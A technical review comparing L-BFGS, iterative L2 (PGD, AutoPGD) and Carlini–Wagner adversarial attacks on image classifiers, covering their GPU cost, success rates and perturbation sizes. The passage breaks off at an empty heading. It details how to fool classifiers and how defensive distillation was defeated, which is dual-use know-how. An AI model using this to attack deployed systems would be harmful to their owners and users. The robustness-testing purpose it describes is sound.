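# Speed and success of L-BFGS, iterative L2 and Carlini–Wagner attacks when GPU time is limited

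## What a targeted attack must achieve and how its cost is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. In the best-known example, adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. Programs that compute such alterations are called attacks, though the people who run them are often testing their own model.

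The L-BFGS attack, the iterative L2 attacks and the Carlini–Wagner attack all use optimisation to look for a very small change to an image that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label. Given enough steps, they almost never fail, but a full Carlini–Wagner run takes tens of thousands of steps for each image, and every step runs the whole network on a graphics processor (GPU).

All of these attacks need white-box access, meaning the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients through it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with black-box settings, where the attacker can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs. Someone testing their own model already has white-box access. Assuming that an outside attacker has it is cautious, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness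 of Neural Networks*, also consider it realistic, because an attacker without the weights can train a substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting images on the original model.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label chosen beforehand. The distinction matters more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, many of them closely related, than on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs), which have ten each. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Classifying a photograph of a dog as an aeroplane is a more telling failure, and usually a harder one to cause.

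### Scores, probabilities and distances

A picture reaches the network as a list of n numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network turns them into one raw score per label. These scores are the logits, written Z₁, Z₂ and so on. A function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

Three labels with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs the first. The cross-entropy loss for a label is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 0.41 for the first label and 2.41 for the third. An attacker who wants the classifier to output the third label has to lower that label's loss from 2.41.

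The perturbation, δ, is the list of changes to the n numbers. Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attack raises one value by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the rest alone, the length is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier used in many of the experiments, takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values as input. Shifting every one by a single grey level (1/255) gives a perturbation of length 2.03. Carlini and Wagner judge such a change impossible to detect by eye.

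Some attacks instead measure size by the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Figures in the two norms are not directly comparable. The one-grey-level shift, for example, has an L∞ norm of only 0.004. Neither norm perfectly measures what people notice.

### The exact problem

Write x for the original image, t for the target label and C(x) for the label that the classifier outputs. The targeted problem is then:

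minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The last condition keeps every pixel value in range, and an attack can easily meet it by clipping any value that falls outside. Carlini and Wagner describe the label condition as highly non-linear and too difficult for existing algorithms to handle directly. This is partly because the output of C changes only in jumps. Most small changes to the image leave the label the same, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to decide how to change the image.

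An attack can keep pixels in range by clipping, a form of projection, which means moving to the nearest point that satisfies a condition. But Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, note that no simple projection exists for a condition on the model's prediction. The nearest point with label t is what the attack is trying to find. So the attacks replace the label condition with a smooth function, such as the cross-entropy loss for t, and minimise a weighted sum of that loss and the distance, with the trade-off constant c as the weight. If c favours distance too much, the image keeps its old label, and if it favours the loss too much, the perturbation is larger than necessary. Nobody knows the right value in advance, and it differs from image to image.

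There is an easier version of the problem, which fixes the size and asks only for success:

minimise J(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here J is the cross-entropy loss and ε is the permitted radius. Both conditions now involve only δ, and projection enforces them. Attacks that solve this version are called fixed-radius attacks, while those that look for the smallest successful perturbation are called minimum-norm attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into the same two families, which it calls FixedBudget and MinNorm.

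A fixed-radius attack solves an easier problem but can take more GPU time overall, because it has to run again for every radius of interest, whereas one minimum-norm run gives an answer for all of them. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports times for 500 CIFAR-10 images on a single GPU. A long fixed-radius attack using projected gradient descent (PGD-10k) took around 18 hours per radius, and a long run of the minimum-norm Carlini–Wagner attack took 55 hours in total. At those rates, the two take about the same time for three radii, and the Carlini–Wagner attack takes less time for four or more.

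### Why a success rate needs company

The success rate of a fixed-radius attack is the share of attempts that reach the target label with a perturbation no larger than ε. Minimum-norm attacks have no such built-in limit, and Carlini and Wagner count every image that ends up with the target label as a success, however large the change. A poor attack can therefore have a high success rate by making large changes to the images.

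Rony and colleagues provide a clear case. On ImageNet, a Carlini–Wagner run cut down to 100 steps hit the target in 99.13% of attempts, against 100% for the full-length run. Judged by success alone, almost all of the computation looks wasted. But the mean L2 perturbation was 4.28 for the short run and 0.96 for the full one. (The full-length figures come from Carlini and Wagner's own experiment on a different sample of images, so the ratio is approximate, but a factor of more than four is hard to put down to sampling.)

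A perturbation size without a success rate misleads just as easily. Carlini and Wagner tested seven loss functions on MNIST. For the hardest target labels, one of the losses they rejected had a mean perturbation of 2.93, compared with 6.03 for the loss they adopted, but it succeeded on only 18% of the images, while the adopted loss succeeded on all of them. The mean covers only successful attacks, so failing on difficult images lowers it. One remedy, which Rony and colleagues use for untargeted attacks, is to report the median over all images and count each failure as if the attack had returned a uniform grey image.

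The size of the perturbation also depends on the target label. Carlini and Wagner report an average case, where the target is a random wrong label, and a worst case, where they attack every wrong label and keep the result for the hardest target. On ImageNet, their L2 attack needed a mean perturbation of 0.32 when any wrong label would do, 0.96 for an average target and 2.22 for the hardest target. The last figure is a low estimate, because they tried only 100 of the 999 wrong labels for each image.

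Even so, testing 100 labels on each of 1,000 images means 100,000 attacks. Some papers use the heading "least likely" for the hardest-target column. This can be confusing because Kurakin and colleagues use the phrase for the label to which the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image, which may not be the hardest label to reach.

### Counting gradient evaluations

Run time in seconds is a poor measure for comparing attacks because it depends on the GPU, the network, the image size and how many images the program processes at once. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact run times because running their L2 attack on hundreds of images in parallel had made it 10 to 100 times faster, while some of the other implementations had not been parallelized this way.

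Counting iterations is not much better. Cinà and colleagues explain that some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings as they run, so one nominal iteration may involve several passes through the model. It is fairer to count the passes themselves. A forward pass computes the logits from the image, and a backward pass computes how the loss would change with each pixel value. One forward and one backward pass for one image make up a gradient evaluation. Cinà and colleagues count the two passes separately, so 2,000 of their queries equal 1,000 gradient evaluations. Multiplying the number of gradient evaluations by the time each one takes on a given machine gives the running time.

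### One gradient evaluation: the fast gradient sign method

At the cheap end of the scale stands the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends exactly one gradient evaluation on an image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it in an untargeted form. The targeted form, as given in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), is:

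x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t))

Every pixel value moves up or down by ε, whichever lowers the loss for the target. This amounts to a single step of gradient descent on the fixed-radius problem, with the radius measured in L∞.

The reasoning behind it starts from a linear model, in which a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average magnitude m. Moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. With Inception's 268,203 values, a shift of one grey level (ε = 1/255) raises the score by about 1,050m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to work on them too, and it often does when any wrong label counts as success. They measured an error rate of 87% on CIFAR-10 with ε at 0.1. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found error rates of 63–69% for values of ε from 2 to 32 grey levels.

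Asking for a particular label changes the picture. Carlini and Wagner gave the method every chance, searching over ε separately for each image and recording a failure only if no value worked:

| Dataset | Easiest label, or untargeted | Average case | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 labels) | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 100% | 2% | 0% |

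The formula itself suggests why. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss for t gives

∇J(x, t) = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇Zᵢ − ∇Zₜ

On a clean image the classifier is usually confident, so the probability of the original label y is close to 1. The other labels' probabilities are close to 0, which leaves a gradient of roughly ∇Z_y − ∇Z_t. The step therefore raises the target's logit relative to the original label's, but it depends very little on the other 998 logits. One of those may well rise faster than the target's and end up the highest.

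A larger ε does not fix this, because all the images the method can make from one starting picture lie along a single path. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives this restriction as the reason its one-step images missed the chosen label. Taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one lets the attack change direction when the image moves toward a third label instead of the target. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet test, an iterated version of the sign method had a success rate of 99% for average targets and 98% for the hardest.

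FGSM is also poor at keeping L2 distance small because it changes nearly every value. Even a step of one grey level has an L2 length of about 2.03 on an Inception input, twice what the Carlini–Wagner attack needed for an average target.

### Who runs these attacks, and on what

The main users of these attacks are people who test models and defences. A successful attack proves that the model is fragile at that distance or less, but a failed one proves very little, since a better attack might have succeeded. Testers therefore cannot settle for the attacks that need the least computation. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then broke it on every image they tried. People who train models on adversarial examples have an even tighter limit on GPU time, because they need new examples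 throughout training.

Much of this work happens on modest hardware. Rony and colleagues measured run times on one GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card with 11 GB of memory. Data-centre cards cost far more, and a student or independent tester may have only a single gaming card or time-limited access to a GPU through a hosted notebook. It is hard to say how many evaluators are in that position.

Contest organisers have deliberately imposed similar limits. The competition rules in *CAAD 2018* (2018) allow an attack 500 seconds for 100 images, or 5 seconds per image, including start-up, on a machine with a Tesla K80. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the rulebook of a black-box contest, allows 900 seconds for 10 images, or 90 seconds per image, also on a Tesla K80.

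## The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and introduced the first of these attacks. They replaced the exact problem with one that a standard solver can handle:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The attack is named after its solver, a limited-memory version of a method by Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. In the original paper, the loss J can be any continuous function. Cross-entropy became the usual choice, and Tabacof and Valle (2015) specify it in their replication in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. Carlini and Wagner write the formula with the squared distance, which is smooth at δ = 0, where the plain norm has no gradient.

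### The search over c

In this formula c multiplies the distance, so the best value is the largest one that still succeeds.

For example, suppose a two-label linear classifier gives the original label a logit 5 higher than the target's, and this lead shrinks by 10 for every unit of distance in the most effective direction. The nearest image with the target label is then 0.5 away. With squared distance, the attack minimises c·s² + log(1 + exp(5 − 10s)) over the distance s. The minimum is at 0.5 when c is 5. When c is 10, the minimum is at 0.38 and the label does not change. When c is 2.5, it is at 0.59, which changes the label but is 18% further than necessary.

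The published descriptions are confusing on this point. Szegedy and colleagues look for the minimum c that yields the target label, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes raising c until the attack succeeds. Both make sense only if c multiplies the loss. Tabacof and Valle do attach it to the loss, and their pseudocode is the clearest account of the search:

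1. Start with a very small c and double it until the solver finds an image with the target label.
2. Take zero as the lower limit and the successful value as the upper limit.
3. Try the midpoint. Lower the upper limit if it succeeds and raise the lower limit if it fails.
4. Repeat until the limits are closer together than the starting value of c.

Each new run of the solver starts from the previous perturbation, which saves iterations. If the first success comes after k doublings, the search takes 2k + 1 runs in all. Tabacof and Valle allowed up to 150 iterations per run, so a search with ten doublings would take at most 3,150 iterations per image and target.

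This procedure would find the exact nearest image if the loss were convex. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the solver can settle in a local minimum, and Szegedy and colleagues therefore describe their result as an approximation.

### How the solver picks a step

Gradient descent requires the user to choose a step length, while Newton's method calculates one from the curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes. For example, if the slope falls from 8 to 6 over a distance of 0.5, it is falling by 4 per unit and should reach zero after another 1.5 units.

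With n pixel values, the curvature is a table of n × n numbers. For Inception v3's 268,203 inputs that comes to 72 billion entries, or 288 GB in 32-bit arithmetic. L-BFGS never builds this table. It stores the last few pairs of vectors, each consisting of a step and the change in gradient that the step produced:

sₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ and yₖ = gₖ₊₁ − gₖ

Here xₖ is the image after k steps and gₖ is the gradient there. These are the many-variable counterparts of the 0.5 and the 2 in the example above. From them the solver builds H, an estimate of the inverse of the curvature table. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, sets out the procedure in an appendix. Each stored pair updates the estimate as follows:

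H_new = Vᵀ H V + ρ s sᵀ, where ρ = 1/(yᵀs) and V = I − ρ y sᵀ

Multiplying H_new by y gives s, so the estimate agrees exactly with what happened on the latest step. In practice, the code applies the pairs directly to the gradient, which takes about 4n multiplications per pair. Ten pairs at Inception's input size need about 11 million multiplications, compared with several billion for a single pass through the network.

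The search direction is d = −Hg, and a line search then decides how far to go along it. (Szegedy and colleagues also call their search over c a line search, but that is a separate, outer loop.) The solver tries the full step first and accepts a step length α if it meets two conditions:

f(x + αd) ≤ f(x) + β′α gᵀd and g(x + αd)ᵀd ≥ β gᵀd

In these formulas, f is the whole objective, including the distance term, and β′ and β are constants with β′ below ½ and β between β′ and 1. The first condition requires the objective to drop enough. The second requires the downhill slope to have flattened, which rules out very short steps and keeps yᵀs positive. If either condition fails, the solver tries another step length, which takes another gradient evaluation.

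The attack uses L-BFGS-B, a variant of L-BFGS that accepts a lower and an upper bound for each variable, because ordinary L-BFGS cannot keep pixel values between 0 and 1. L-BFGS-B follows a downhill path, changing direction whenever a value reaches a bound, until its quadratic estimate of the objective stops falling. It then fixes the values that have reached their bounds and uses the curvature estimate to adjust the others. On MNIST the bounds matter from the first step, because most background pixels start at exactly 0 and can only increase.

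### Memory is a minor cost

Caffe2's *torch.optim.lbfgs.LBFGS Class Reference* warns that PyTorch's version of L-BFGS is "very memory intensive". That is true when the variables are a network's weights. With 100 million weights and the default history of 100 pairs, the stored vectors would fill 80 GB.

In an attack the variables are pixel values. Ten pairs for one 299 × 299 × 3 image take

10 × 2 × 268,203 × 4 bytes ≈ 21 MB

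or 43 MB in 64-bit arithmetic. Even the default history of 100 pairs would need only 215 MB. Tabacof and Valle chose a second-order solver for this reason: their largest input had 146,523 values, and they stored 15 pairs. A hundred images with ten 32-bit pairs each would need 2.1 GB, which fits on an 11 GB gaming card with room left for the network.

### What slows it down

The delays occur because the steps must run in sequence. Each trial in a line search depends on the result of the previous one, and the next iteration cannot begin until the line search ends. SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python, allows up to 20 trials per line search and 15,000 iterations by default.

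For one image, L-BFGS is no worse than gradient descent in this respect, since both take their steps in sequence. L-BFGS is at a disadvantage with many images because a GPU is efficient only when it processes many at once. Gradient descent can move a whole batch forward one step with each pass through the network. Under L-BFGS, each image needs its own stored pairs and step length. The first trial step may work for one image while another needs five trials, and images also finish at different times.

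L-BFGS can attack a batch at once by joining the images into one long vector and minimising the sum of their objectives, but then all the images share one step length, and a step that suits most of them may fail because of a few. The few stored pairs must also describe the curvature for all the images together. PyTorch's L-BFGS class works this way if given a whole batch, because it allows only one parameter group and keeps one history. The class also has no option for bounds.

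SciPy's L-BFGS-B runs on the CPU and accepts one starting vector and one objective per call. Any attack built on it must therefore loop over the images or join them into one vector, and must pass data between the CPU and GPU each time it evaluates the objective. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs*, which cites Tabacof and Valle, imports SciPy's optimisers. The solver in pytorch-minimize's *Source code for torchmin.constrained.lbfgsb* handles bounds on PyTorch tensors, which can stay on the GPU, but each solver object still holds a single history.

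L-BFGS can in principle be batched across images. BoTorch, a library for Bayesian optimisation, includes a port of SciPy's L-BFGS-B that evaluates many independent problems together. An attack could use the same design, keeping a separate history for each image and evaluating all pending trial points in one pass through the network. Each image's line search would still be sequential, but the GPU would process many images at once.

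It is hard to say how much time this would save, because accounts of the attack usually describe its speed without giving figures. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that constrained optimisation had required too much computation to run inside a training loop. Bell describes both the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version as faster than L-BFGS, though with larger perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues were able to do some training on adversarial examples by keeping a pool of them and replacing only part of it at a time. Their small MNIST network reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with weight decay alone.

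### Cross-entropy and a fixed c

A single value of c has to work all the way from the original image to the target label, which Carlini and Wagner argue is impossible with cross-entropy. They report that its average gradient is 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. They multiply the loss by c, so c must be around a million before the image moves at all. By the time the image nears the boundary, the gradient is half a million times larger. The loss then overwhelms the distance term, and the solver moves in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, however large the resulting perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues multiply the distance by c instead, so c must be around a millionth, but the imbalance is the same.

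The argument is sound for a loss built directly on the target's probability, but it fits cross-entropy less well. With two labels, the gradient of the probability pₜ is pₜ(1 − pₜ) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor is tiny when pₜ is a millionth and largest at the boundary. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of pₜ, which cancels the factor pₜ. The size of its gradient is therefore (1 − pₜ) times that of the logit difference, and this factor is nearly 1 at the original image and one half at the boundary. The reported figures look like gradients of the probability itself, or like the result of a calculation that lost precision.

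Cross-entropy performed worse in Carlini and Wagner's tests than the margin loss they adopted. On MNIST, with the same optimiser and the same search over c, both losses succeeded every time, but cross-entropy needed a mean L2 perturbation of 4.35 for an average target, against 3.47 for the margin loss. One possible cause is that cross-entropy keeps falling after the target label has won, so the solver can overshoot, whereas the margin loss stops falling once it reaches its floor.

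### Failure on distilled networks

Rounding defeated the attack on defensively distilled networks. Defensive distillation divides a network's logits by a constant T, called the temperature, during training and not afterwards. Carlini and Wagner used a temperature of 100. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one.

Softmax can underflow when logits differ by that much. In 32-bit arithmetic the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so exp(−z) rounds to zero once z passes roughly 104. A target logit that trailed by 5 before distillation might trail by 500 afterwards, which makes its computed probability, and any gradient calculated through it, exactly 0. The squared distance also has zero gradient at the original image, so the solver stops where it started. With SciPy's default tolerance, it also stops when the gradient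 is nonzero but no component exceeds 0.00001.

Carlini and Wagner got L-BFGS to work again by replacing cross-entropy with a loss computed from the logits. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also repaired the attack by restoring the gradient. Carlini and Wagner give no success rate or perturbation size for the repaired attack, but the diagnosis is convincing because neither change alters the network's weights, so the adversarial examples must already have existed.

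Many libraries now calculate cross-entropy directly from the logits in one operation, so the gradient does not vanish even when the probability rounds to zero. MindSpore's attack imports a loss of this kind. A tester can recognise a vanished gradient because the run ends almost immediately and returns the image unchanged.

### Measured success and perturbation size

Szegedy and colleagues report that they found a close adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network they studied, including small MNIST classifiers and AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. Replications are unlikely to have a lower success rate, because the usual procedure keeps changing c until the attack succeeds. The distances between the original and adversarial examples are therefore more informative than the success rate.

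The original paper gives them as the root-mean-square (RMS) change per value, which is the L2 length divided by √n. An MNIST image has 784 values, so multiplying by 28 recovers the length. Bell repeated part of the experiment with 300 adversarial examples per network:

| MNIST network | Szegedy and colleagues, RMS (L2) | Bell, RMS (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 0.062 (1.7) | 0.123 (3.4) |
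| Linear, medium weight decay | 0.100 (2.8) | 0.178 (5.0) |
| Linear, heavy weight decay | 0.140 (3.9) | 0.278 (7.8) |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.058 (1.6) | 0.086 (2.4) |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.065 (1.8) | 0.087 (2.4) |

Bell's perturbations are between 1.3 and 2 times as long as the original ones. This could be because the networks differed (the original hidden layers used sigmoid units and Bell's used ReLU) or because Bell searched less thoroughly over c. The ranking is similar, and heavily regularised linear classifiers needed by far the largest changes in both studies. Bell also attacked convolutional networks, where the RMS change was between 0.09 and 0.12.

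The attack needed much smaller changes per value on ImageNet networks. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues measured an average of 0.0065, less than two grey levels, over 64 randomly chosen images, all of which the network then labelled as ostriches. Bell measured 0.0107 over 112 examples on VGG16, a later ImageNet network.

Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each of three networks. The changes had a standard deviation of 18.3 grey levels for a linear MNIST classifier, 23.0 for a convolutional one and 1.9 for OverFeat, an ImageNet network. On the 0–1 scale these are 0.072, 0.090 and 0.0075, close to the 2013 results. Their table also lists average changes as high as 118 grey levels, which cannot be the actual size of the changes in images that look unaltered. Converting from standardised pixels probably added the dataset's mean brightness to every difference.

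None of this shows how far L-BFGS falls short of later attacks on the same network. Carlini and Wagner left L-BFGS out of their results tables and compared their L2 attack with DeepFool, an earlier, untargeted L2 attack that they describe as finding closer adversarial examples than L-BFGS.

The attack remained available as a reference implementation for some years. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, revised 2018) lists it first among the library's attacks. Bell's 2024 replication still used L-BFGS, but mainly on MNIST, and most of its ImageNet results came from sign-based attacks. It is unclear whether any comparison of attacks from 2025 or 2026 still includes it.

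## Iterative L2 gradient attacks

The iterative L2 attacks are fixed-radius attacks that extend the fast gradient sign method from one step to many, with the radius ε measured in L2 instead of L∞. Their step lengths are set in advance, and in the basic version every step has the same length. L-BFGS, by contrast, uses part of its running time to compute how far to move at each step.

### The update

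The attack starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the target, g = ∇J(xₖ, t).
2. Move a distance α against it: z = xₖ − α·g/‖g‖₂.
3. If z is further than ε from the original, pull it back along a straight line to x + ε·(z − x)/‖z − x‖₂.
4. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1. The result is xₖ₊₁.

An untargeted attack uses the loss for the original label and adds the step instead of subtracting it.

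For example, if an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the gradient stays at (3, 4), an attack with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04 changes the pixels by −0.024 and −0.032 at each step. After three steps the perturbation would have length 0.12, so the attack scales it down to (−0.06, −0.08), which has length 0.1. The pixel with the larger gradient changes more, whereas the sign method would have changed both equally. If the loss were linear, no other perturbation of length 0.1 would lower it more.

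Clipping cannot push the image back outside the radius, because the original pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so clipping can only move a value closer to its original. Each iteration requires one gradient evaluation and a little arithmetic on the pixels.

### One name, several algorithms

Papers call this family the basic iterative method, the iterative fast gradient method or projected gradient descent (PGD), and readers can't tell from the name alone which algorithm someone ran. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) uses 10 steps of length ε/10, while *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues) uses 20 steps of length 0.15ε. The version of PGD described in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) can start from a random point inside the radius.

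In *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019) define L2 PGD as a gradient step followed by pixel clipping, with no fixed radius. The size of the perturbation therefore depends on the step length and on when the attack stops. They state that PGD is faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack and produces larger perturbations, but they give no timings. They add that the two attacks become similar with parameters set carefully for each image.

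### Step length and starting point

K steps of length α can move the image at most K·α, so K·α must be at least ε for the image to reach the edge of the ε-ball. Chen and colleagues' setting gives exactly ε, so the image reaches the edge only if all ten steps point the same way. Dong and colleagues' setting gives 3ε, so the image can reach the edge in seven steps and move along it for the other 13.

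If the steps are long, the image keeps jumping over the best point instead of settling on it, because dividing by ‖g‖₂ keeps each step at length α even where the gradient is small. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares L2 step lengths from ε down to ε/75 over 150 steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. A length of ε/4 was best or close to best on every network. An attack can also shorten its steps during the run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes two schedules for this. One cuts the step length tenfold at two points, and the other lowers it from 2ε to 0 along a cosine curve.

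Random starts help when the path from the original image leads to a poor local minimum. The tester runs the attack from several random points within the radius and keeps the best result, so computation rises in proportion to the number of starts. The 2019 comparison took the best of 10 starts for each step length, or 1,500 gradient evaluations. A random start can also hurt a short run. In a space with 268,203 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a point drawn uniformly from the ball is a perturbation of almost full length in a useless direction, and the attack has to use steps to replace it. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, varied the step length at random instead of restarting, and report better results than standard PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no extra computation.

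### AutoPGD

Croce and Hein designed AutoPGD so that the tester chooses only the number of steps. Written for a loss that the attack lowers, with P for operations 3 and 4 and η for the current step length, the update is:

z = P(xₖ − η·g/‖g‖₂)

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75·(z − xₖ) + 0.25·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

The last term is momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. The step length η starts at 2ε, the full width of the ball. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss, or if η did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving η, it resumes the search from the best image so far.

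With a budget of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halving η at all eight would reduce it from 2ε to ε/128. With a budget of 25, the first checkpoint comes at step 6. A short run is therefore a different search from the first steps of a long one, so a tester with little GPU time should set the true budget at the start instead of stopping a long run early.

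AutoPGD is modestly stronger than well-tuned PGD. Croce and Hein compared the two on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, measuring robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still labels correctly under attack. With cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed setting, PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, and 54.00% under AutoPGD. With two other losses, the differences were 1.0 and 1.9 points. But finding the best fixed setting required a full run of each of six versions of PGD. AutoPGD remains in use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes the number of iterations as its only free setting.

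The standard AutoPGD evaluation also includes a targeted version, which attacks the nine highest-scoring wrong labels with 100 steps each. It counts any wrong label as a success, so its results are not targeted success rates in the sense used here. On five CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 radius of 0.5, these 900 gradient evaluations lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points more than a single untargeted run of 100 steps. On an ImageNet network at radius 3, they lowered it by 3.2 points more, to 28.3% rather than 31.5%.

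### Searching over the radius

A tester can turn a fixed-radius attack into a minimum-norm attack by running it at several radii and keeping the smallest successful perturbation. Running 100 steps at each of ten radii takes 1,000 gradient evaluations for each image and target.

The order in which radii are tried greatly affects how many are needed. Chen and colleagues tried every L2 radius from 0.01 to 10 at intervals of 0.01, which makes 1,000 radii and, at 10 steps each, 10,000 gradient evaluations. A binary search, like the one L-BFGS uses for c, halves the remaining interval with each radius, so 10 radii narrow a range of 10 to just under 0.01, which is the same resolution. Dong and colleagues used a binary search with 20 steps at each radius.

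Binary search is reliable only if an attack that succeeds at one radius ε also succeeds at every larger one. A larger ball contains all the images in the smaller ball, so it also contains a solution, but the attack may miss it because its steps grow with ε. A full grid search protects against this. Keeping the smallest successful perturbation from any step of any run is a precaution that needs less compute.

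Wu and colleagues entered a contest that allowed 25 minutes for targeted attacks on 550 images, or 2.7 seconds per image. Their entry made a first pass on a separate Inception v3 network. It then attacked two other networks jointly, trying up to three groups of settings from gentlest to strongest, and returned the first image that fooled both. Its published settings allow at most 290 gradient evaluations per image. Steps were long while the target's probability was low and shrank as it rose to 0.5. Changing the step length and the weighting of the networks in this way improved the contest score from 41.00 to 39.82 (lower is better, and a failure counts as 64). With further changes, the entry won the targeted track.

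Fixed-radius attacks can take more steps than Carlini–Wagner attacks, even at a single radius. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) lists a fixed-radius attack with 100 steps, 20 restarts and 9 target labels, for a total of 18,000 steps per image. The Carlini–Wagner runs in the same paper used 1,000 steps for each of 9 values of c, for a total of 9,000.

### Why a run fails

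An attack may fail because the allowed radius is too small. Bezirganyan and Sergoyan (2022), in *A Brief Comparison Between White Box, Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, limited their attacks on a CIFAR-10 network to radii of at most 0.5. This was enough in L2, but in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, even their iterative attacks reached the target in only 11% of attempts. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations that Chen and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 had an average L1 length of 13.6, about 27 times the limit, so the network's resistance at that radius is not evidence that it is robust.

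Steps that are too large produce the same visible failure. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss stops improving after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and those did not give better results either. Adding iterations to such a run wastes GPU time, and a success rate that stays flat as iterations increase is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

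The gradient can also vanish in an untargeted attack, which uses the cross-entropy gradient for the original label y instead of the target. This gradient is close to zero when the network is almost certain of y. One CIFAR-10 defence had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. At an L∞ radius of 0.031, untargeted AutoPGD with cross-entropy reduced this to 79.67%, while a combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Croce and Hein showed that dividing the logits by a constant restored most of the attack's strength.

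Targeted attacks largely escape this problem, because a confident network still gives them a gradient of roughly ∇Z_y − ∇Z_t. They fail when the code calculates the target's probability first and rounds it to zero, as happened to L-BFGS on distilled networks. Dividing by ‖g‖₂ corrects for a gradient that is merely small, but a gradient of exactly zero has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative is a ratio of logit differences. Its targeted form, which the attack raises, is

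−(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2)

where Z₍₁₎ is the largest logit, Z₍₃₎ the third largest and so on. With logits of 10, 4, 2 and 0 and the second label as target, it equals −6/9, and multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it unchanged. It rewards the target only for beating the original label, however, so a third label can still come out on top.

### Distances compared with Carlini–Wagner

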